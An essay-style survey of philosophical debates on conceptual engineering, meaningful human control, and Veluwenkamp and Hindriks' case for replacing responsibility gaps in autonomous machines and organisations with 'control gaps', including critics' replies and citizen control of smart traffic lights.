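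Matthieu Queloz had already rejected these answers because they fail to solve what he calls the *authority problem*, which is to explain what reason people have to let a new concept guide their thought and conduct. Precision and consistency are not enough. If a more consistent concept of a person permitted infanticide, its consistency would give us little reason to adopt it. Queloz instead proposes that a concept should serve concerns that its users already have and would endorse on reflection.

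Köhler and Veluwenkamp object that this conflates reasons that people can recognise from their own point of view with good normative reasons, which people may be unable to see. They imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. There is decisive reason to include these couples, but some members have no concerns, even on reflection, that the change would serve. On Queloz's account, we have no reason to offer those members. Köhler and Veluwenkamp see no reason why the community should not revise the concept anyway.

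They conclude that conceptual engineers should look to *normative functions*. A concept has the normative function of producing an effect if using it produces that effect in the relevant circumstances and people have normative reason to use it for that reason. The reason may be moral, or it may concern knowledge or a person's own well-being. The concept's most important normative function guides its revision, as the purpose of cutting food guides the design of a kitchen knife. Other considerations also limit the revision, just as a knife should not be made from toxic material, however well it cuts.

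Normative functions also make better sense of ordinary arguments about words. A couple may disagree about whether sex with a humanoid doll is cheating. Jared Riggs pointed out that people usually have no idea why a concept has persisted, so they can hardly be arguing about its etiological function. But they do have views about why it matters to call something cheating. They might think it indicates that someone has undermined a special relationship, and disagree about whether sex with the doll does that.

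The marriage example works only if opponents of same-sex marriage have a reason to accept it that none of their concerns supports. Köhler and Veluwenkamp accept this and hold that normative inquiry can generally discover such reasons. Veluwenkamp's 2017 objection to Parfit and Scanlon, that their moral standards may not hold from every perspective, makes this harder to defend. He can still say that the opponents have reason to accept same-sex marriage, but they can make the same claim for their own concept, and appealing to normative functions does not settle who is right. Queloz has since developed his side of the dispute in his book *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), which, according to his page *Theoretical Philosophy*, builds on the article that Köhler and Veluwenkamp criticise.

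Hopster and Löhr, in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that conceptual engineers often want only to adapt a concept to new conditions, rather than improve a bad one. The idea of normative functions is compatible with this, since what we have reason to want from a concept can change with our circumstances. Köhler and Veluwenkamp suggest that a society with AI may need a concept of responsibility that avoids responsibility gaps, while another version may have been better before AI. The two pairs later worked together on *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* on how technologies such as AI and genetic engineering disrupt concepts and how conceptual engineering can respond.

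### Does revision change the subject?

Critics of meaningful human control object that its defenders have stopped talking about control. The general form of this objection goes back to P. F. Strawson. If people ask whether anyone controls a weapon, and a philosopher answers using a new conception of control, she may not have answered their question.

In 2022, Veluwenkamp and colleagues replied that what counts as the same subject depends on why we are asking. In debates about autonomous weapons, people ask about control because they want to know who is responsible. Any conception of control that is suitably connected to responsibility is therefore still on the subject, and the remaining question is which one serves that purpose best. They claimed only that a shared role is *sometimes* a reason to treat two conceptions as being about the same subject.

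Köhler and Veluwenkamp go further, arguing that if a revised concept of free will preserved everything that made free will important, it should not matter whether we were still talking about the same thing. Their view also avoids a problem for etiological functions. Another community might have a concept just like our concept of marriage that had persisted for different reasons. The two concepts would differ in etiological function but would plainly be about the same subject.

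The stronger reply requires a precise statement of what matters. Suppose control matters because we can use it to identify who must answer for a harm. We could also identify that person through a law that made owners answer for everything their machines did, but owning a machine is not controlling it. A defender can say that control matters because we can use it to identify who *deserves* blame. The law would not establish that, but people who disagree about control often also disagree about who deserves blame. Sparrow could say that nobody deserves blame for an outcome they could not influence, and that robust tracking control therefore lacks what made control matter.

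### Getting people to adopt a concept

A well-designed concept may be useless if nobody will use it. Speakers do not change their habits because a philosopher recommends it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can deliberately change what words mean. Köhler and Veluwenkamp answer that whether people ought to adopt a concept is a separate question from how to get them to adopt it. If we could spread the new concept of marriage without persuading its opponents, we would still have to ask whether they ought to use it. Köhler and Veluwenkamp think this could happen, because people already seem to have concepts that their own concerns give them no reason to use. They concede that designers of concepts should consider whether a concept is usable and likely to last. These arguments support their account of what to aim for, but do not show how to bring about a particular change.

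Queloz fears that if the opponents cannot accept the reasons for a change, only coercion or manipulation is left. Köhler and Veluwenkamp compare the case with taxation. A government does not have to justify each tax to every taxpayer by that taxpayer's values, as long as it can justify its procedure for setting taxes. The comparison works for marriage, a legal status that parliaments can change, but less well for freedom or control, because no legislature decides what those words mean in general. Köhler and Veluwenkamp grant that philosophers still have to work out which institutions could justify such changes.

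They published another paper on conceptual ethics, *Conceptual ethics and the ethics of implementation: case for divorce?*, in *Synthese* in October 2025, according to RSS Parrot's *Faculty of Philosophy*, which relays the Groningen faculty's publications. The University of Groningen also lists *How to do conceptual ethics* and *Proper foundations for conceptual ethics* among Veluwenkamp's publications, as well as two titles that connect conceptual engineering with design, *Impactful Conceptual Engineering* and *Rethinking philosophical methodology*.

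Designers can avoid part of the problem by putting a conception into effect without changing how anyone speaks. For example, a decentralised network can keep any single company from dominating its users, even if those users still think of freedom as non-interference. This makes Queloz's worry more pressing, because users may never learn that someone chose a conception for them. In the social media example, a survey of stakeholders identifies freedom as a value, but Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven choose non-domination by philosophical argument. The method would be easier to justify to users if designers also asked them which kind of freedom they wanted.

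## Groningen: from responsibility gaps to control gaps (2023 to 2026)

Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks, a fellow philosopher at Groningen, argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. They recommend dropping the concept altogether, as conceptual engineers sometimes do with other concepts. They think the real danger is that machines and organisations act with too little control, which they call a *control gap*.

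*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) made this case for machines. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) extended it to collective agents such as companies, universities and states, and set out its main argument in numbered steps. It also replaced Fischer and Ravizza's term "guidance control" with "moral control", so that the theory would not depend on one account of the control that responsibility requires.

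### Agents, operators and enablers

A *minimal agent* has states such as beliefs and intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A *moral agent* also has *moral control*, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mostly assume that autonomous machines are minimal agents and that collective agents are moral agents.

A company can be an agent in its own right because its procedures may produce a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a board of three votes separately on whether a product is safe, legal and profitable, and launches it if all three votes pass. If each member doubts a different one, every vote passes two to one, and the board launches a product that each member would have rejected.

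*Operators* contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, as teachers do in a school. *Enablers* design, build, maintain or regulate the agent. A fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators, so there is no operator to blame when it does harm. When a company does harm, it has operators, but each of them may have an excuse.

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from such cases. *Fatalists* such as Sparrow conclude that we may have to do without autonomous machines. *Quietists* such as David Copp and Philip Pettit, who write about organisations, say that we can blame the organisation itself, which leaves no gap. Copp supposes that a company is only a minimal agent and that everyone in it has a justification or excuse for their part in some wrong. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the company must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and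 Hindriks object that the company might respond only to reasons of self-interest. It would then be exempt from blame, however strongly we felt that someone must be at fault.

### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the concept of a responsibility gap contradicts itself:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. We cannot blame any human being for it.
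3. Whenever blame is fitting, we have a reason to attribute it.
4. We have a reason to attribute blame only if we are able to do so.
5. So if blame is fitting, we can attribute it.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

The first two steps are their definition of a responsibility gap. The third follows from how they use "fitting". The fourth applies the principle that *reason implies can*, meaning nobody has a reason to do the impossible. For example, a crash survivor has no reason to travel back in time and prevent the crash.

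The argument fails if the artificial agent is a moral agent. Suppose a bank cheats its customers and is to blame, but all its employees have excuses. Blame is fitting and we can attribute it to the bank, as step 5 requires, but we cannot blame any human being, so steps 1 and 2 are both true. To restore the contradiction, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to change step 2 to "We cannot blame anyone, human or artificial", which is close to how they paraphrase it elsewhere in the paper. The bank's case would then not be a responsibility gap.

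The argument needs no such repair for machines that are only minimal agents, and critics have to reject a premise. They could argue against step 4 that if I have gambled away the money I owe Anna, I still seem to have a reason to repay her, although I can't. A defender could reply that I only have reason to do what is still possible, such as apologising and starting to save.

Critics can also define the gap as Da Silva (2024) does in *Responsibility Gaps*, as a mismatch between the responsibility we can attribute and the amount there should be according to robust intuitions. This definition is coherent, since intuitions can conflict with a theory. To answer it, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have to show that the intuitions are mistaken, which much of their 2024 paper tries to do.

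### Why blame seems to go missing

Someone is blameworthy for a wrong only if they are a moral agent, did or caused it, and knew or should have known what they were doing. Even then, they may have a justification, as when someone breaks a promise to help a friend move because their mother needs urgent care, or an excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that is not their fault. Young children are exempt because they do not yet have enough moral control. Something terrible can therefore happen without anyone being to blame, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the *no-blame point*. People who overlook this may conclude too quickly that blame is fitting.

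The *indirect-blame point* is that people can be to blame for something they could no longer control when it happened, like the drunk driver on whom the tracing condition is modelled. The person to blame may also be someone other than the one who did the harm, as when a saboteur damages another person's car. In another example, a machine at an industrial plant fails and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because safety officers and managers were supposed to put safety measures in place and check them. Those enablers neglected their job, so they are indirectly to blame. Negligent engineers can be to blame in the same way for what a self-driving car does.

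This also answers Pettit's worry that people could use responsibility gaps as loopholes. Anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong in order to escape blame is to blame for setting it up. The answer is less complete for a company that has no such plan but profits from a product whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Whether the company is to blame depends on whether it should have learned more about the product before selling it.

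Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a third source of error the *anthropomorphic mistake*. Sparrow points out that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge, and Johannes Himmelreich includes a similar comparison in his definition of a responsibility gap. But if the weapon is a minimal agent, a young child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase. If an adult had given the toddler a gun, we would blame the adult, and that blame would again be indirect.

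Sparrow can restate his worry without the comparison, because his demand that someone answer for deaths in war applies whatever kind of agent did the killing. If an army took every reasonable precaution and its weapon still killed surrendering soldiers, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to call the killing a blameless accident. Sparrow would say that an army should not use weapons that can kill people with no one to blame.

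### Control gaps and the duty to close them

An agent has a control gap if its actual causal control falls short of the moral control that it should have or emulate. An agent emulates moral control when it acts as if it responded to moral reasons. A self-driving car, for example, must brake for cyclists even if it doesn't understand why they matter.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain how much control is enough by comparing two drivers. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home without an accident, because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober driver crashes because the sun is in her eyes. She has been neither negligent nor reckless and is not to blame, so they infer that the risk was acceptable despite the crash. On their account, an agent therefore has a control gap if and only if it poses a risk to others that is morally unacceptable for that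 type of agent.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a *duty of moral control* to prevent or close such gaps. This is a second-order duty to ensure that an agent can fulfil its other duties. Moral agents have this duty for themselves, and enablers have it for the artificial agents they make possible. The account does not quite fit machines, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write as if any artificial agent could violate its own obligations, but on their account only moral agents have obligations. For a car, both the duty of moral control and the duties it serves have to belong to people.

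Enablers who leave a control gap open are directly to blame for doing so, even if nothing goes wrong, and indirectly to blame for any harm that results. In a company, bad management may leave employees short of supplies or under too much pressure, and they then make excusable mistakes. If the managers are to blame and the employees are not, this suggests a control gap but does not prove there is one.

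A blameless accident doesn't necessarily mean that the risk was acceptable. Suppose a car has a fatal flaw that no available test could have found. Its engineers are not to blame for the first crash, but a risk of killing hundreds of people hardly seems acceptable. The car would then have a control gap that was nobody's fault, although Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute such gaps to a failure by enablers. They could reply that enablers' duty includes closing gaps as they are discovered, so the engineers would be to blame for a second crash if they knew of the flaw and left the car on the road. This is a sensible rule, but nobody would be at fault for the lack of control in the first crash.

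### Four ways to close a control gap

Enablers can increase an agent's control or reduce the amount of control it needs. The most ambitious way to increase control is to turn a minimal agent into a moral agent, or to restore moral control to a moral agent that has lost some of it. Christian List proposed that regulators should permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible. For machines, he would accept legal representatives who can answer for them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that naming a representative may settle who is responsible but does not make the machine safer.

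Meaningful human control is another way to increase control. At Delft its purpose was to prevent responsibility gaps, but here it is to reduce risk. A semi-autonomous machine and its operators together form a system that can emulate moral control if the operators understand the machine and can intervene when they have reason to. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend the idea to organisations, where it means aligning people's roles so that, for example, a warning reaches the person who can act on it. The enablers of a machine with no operators cannot use this method, so they have to rely on the others.

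Safety engineering reduces the control an agent needs by putting barriers around the agent. Some barriers, such as software that limits the financial risks an employee can take, prevent accidents. Others, such as a backup generator in a power cut, limit the damage. *Social control* changes the circumstances in which the agent operates, through law or self-regulation. A regulator might keep drones away from built-up areas, or require an online casino to obtain a security certificate.

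### Is it enough to make fewer mistakes than people?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke objected in 2024 that this theory would admit any machine as soon as it made fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this, saying that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines because we may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not similar flaws in a machine that could have been built without them.

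Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis injures far fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do, but its cars sometimes enter motorway lanes closed for roadworks. A regulator bars them from motorways but lets them continue in the city. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' account, the taxis may have a control gap on motorways despite being safer than human drivers overall, because engineers could correct the fault and because the control an agent needs depends on where it operates. That gap could justify the ban, which would be a case of social control.

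But the ban may send passengers back to human drivers, who injure more people. The reply allows for a stricter standard but does not specify how strict it should be, or how many extra injuries would be too many to justify it. The answer depends on what counts as "morally acceptable", and the theory does not explain how to decide that, so two regulators could both accept the definition of a control gap and still disagree about the taxis.

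### The case for keeping responsibility gaps

Defenders of the concept of responsibility gaps often begin with Matthias's learning machines. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, his point is that it no longer seems right to trace such a machine's errors to its designers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this point to AI agents, which may depart from a user's instructions because of errors or because a third party has inserted other instructions. The paper cites Veluwenkamp and Hindriks but still holds that responsibility gaps occur, since nobody fully controls such an agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that people who release an agent they know is unpredictable may be to blame for taking that risk, even if they could not foresee the particular harm.

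De Jong's argument in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) is harder to answer. De Jong thinks the worry is justified when many people are involved without any obvious collaboration. Suppose twenty engineers at five firms each make a small, forgivable mistake, and together the mistakes make a car deadly. No single mistake deserves much blame, so the indirect-blame point does not help unless someone had a duty to check how the parts worked together. Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that responsibility gaps in AI come down either to this problem of many hands or to the problem of collective agency. If that is right, the difficulty remains but is not specific to AI.

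Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, also rejects the gap, but thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the control and knowledge conditions a red herring, because evidence from cognitive science shows that individual humans face very similar problems with both. This challenges the idea that a lack of control makes AI a special problem for responsibility. It is a weaker objection to the duty of moral control, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply that duty to humans too.

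*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how people harmed in such cases can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to *reactive attitudes* such as resentment and indignation. Someone injured by a car may want to know whom to resent. Closing the control gap will protect other people, but if nobody was to blame for the accident, the theory gives the victim nobody to resent. Victims can reasonably want more than a lower risk of future accidents, though this does not show that someone must be to blame.

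### Revising the concept instead

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) compares definitions of responsibility gaps in the literatures on technology and on collective agents, and concludes that the current concept is defective. This time he proposes to revise it by splitting it into two more precise concepts. An *epistemic responsibility gap* occurs when it is difficult to identify who is to blame. A *control misalignment* concerns how control is distributed. He argues that the two concepts offer better guidance for developing and overseeing artificial agents, because the first helps with assigning blame and the second with giving control to the right agents.

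*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives an example of the first concept. Someone may hide their control of an AI agent behind anonymous shell companies. If the agent then does harm, that person may well be to blame, but investigators cannot find them. Better records or a duty to register owners could close this gap, but neither would help if nobody were to blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist, but they explain in a footnote that they reject only the *metaphysical* conception, on which responsibility itself is lacking, and that other conceptions may be useful. They also mention opaque algorithms and complicated organisations as obstacles to finding out who is to blame, but set them aside because the debate was about a deeper problem. In 2025 Veluwenkamp uses "responsibility gap" to mean these obstacles, so his claim that such gaps exist doesn't contradict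 the earlier denial.

By the standard Veluwenkamp defended with Köhler, this revision keeps to the subject only if the new concept preserves what made the old one important. It probably does for an accident investigator, who needs to find out who was at fault, but it does not for Sparrow, who was asking whether anyone deserves the blame. The revised concept assumes that someone does, and the argument for that assumption is still the one Veluwenkamp developed with Hindriks. Defenders of the wider concept also care about more than blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish several forms of responsibility and criticise those who treat the gap as a false problem or reduce it to one dimension. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, only their culpability gap concerns blame and legal liability, while another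 concerns the difficulty of tracing and explaining what complex systems do.

### Control by citizens

Veluwenkamp's recent work on public systems also concerns the distribution of control. The University of Groningen lists *Responsibly Engineering Control* among his publications, and *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic* (Vos, 2025) describes his project on smart traffic lights, which the SIDN Fund supports. Before studying philosophy, Veluwenkamp developed software for large telecommunications companies, where he and his colleagues discussed ethical concerns only at the coffee machine.

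Smart traffic lights use cameras to decide, for instance, whether cyclists go first in heavy rain or whether lorries carrying sugar beet get priority during the harvest. Veluwenkamp objects that outsiders can hardly tell how these decisions are made, citizens struggle to contest them, and no politician answers for them. He is developing a model that rates public systems from one to five stars for democratic control. A system scores higher if citizens can file objections, if people can see the values behind it, and if citizen panels contribute to its design.

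The rating measures something different from a control gap. Very safe traffic lights could earn one star because nobody outside the traffic department had any say in them, and dangerous ones could earn five if citizens chose priorities that put cyclists at risk. Citizen panels could help with the question that the taxi case left open by discussing how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, but a majority can accept a risk that it has no right to impose on others.
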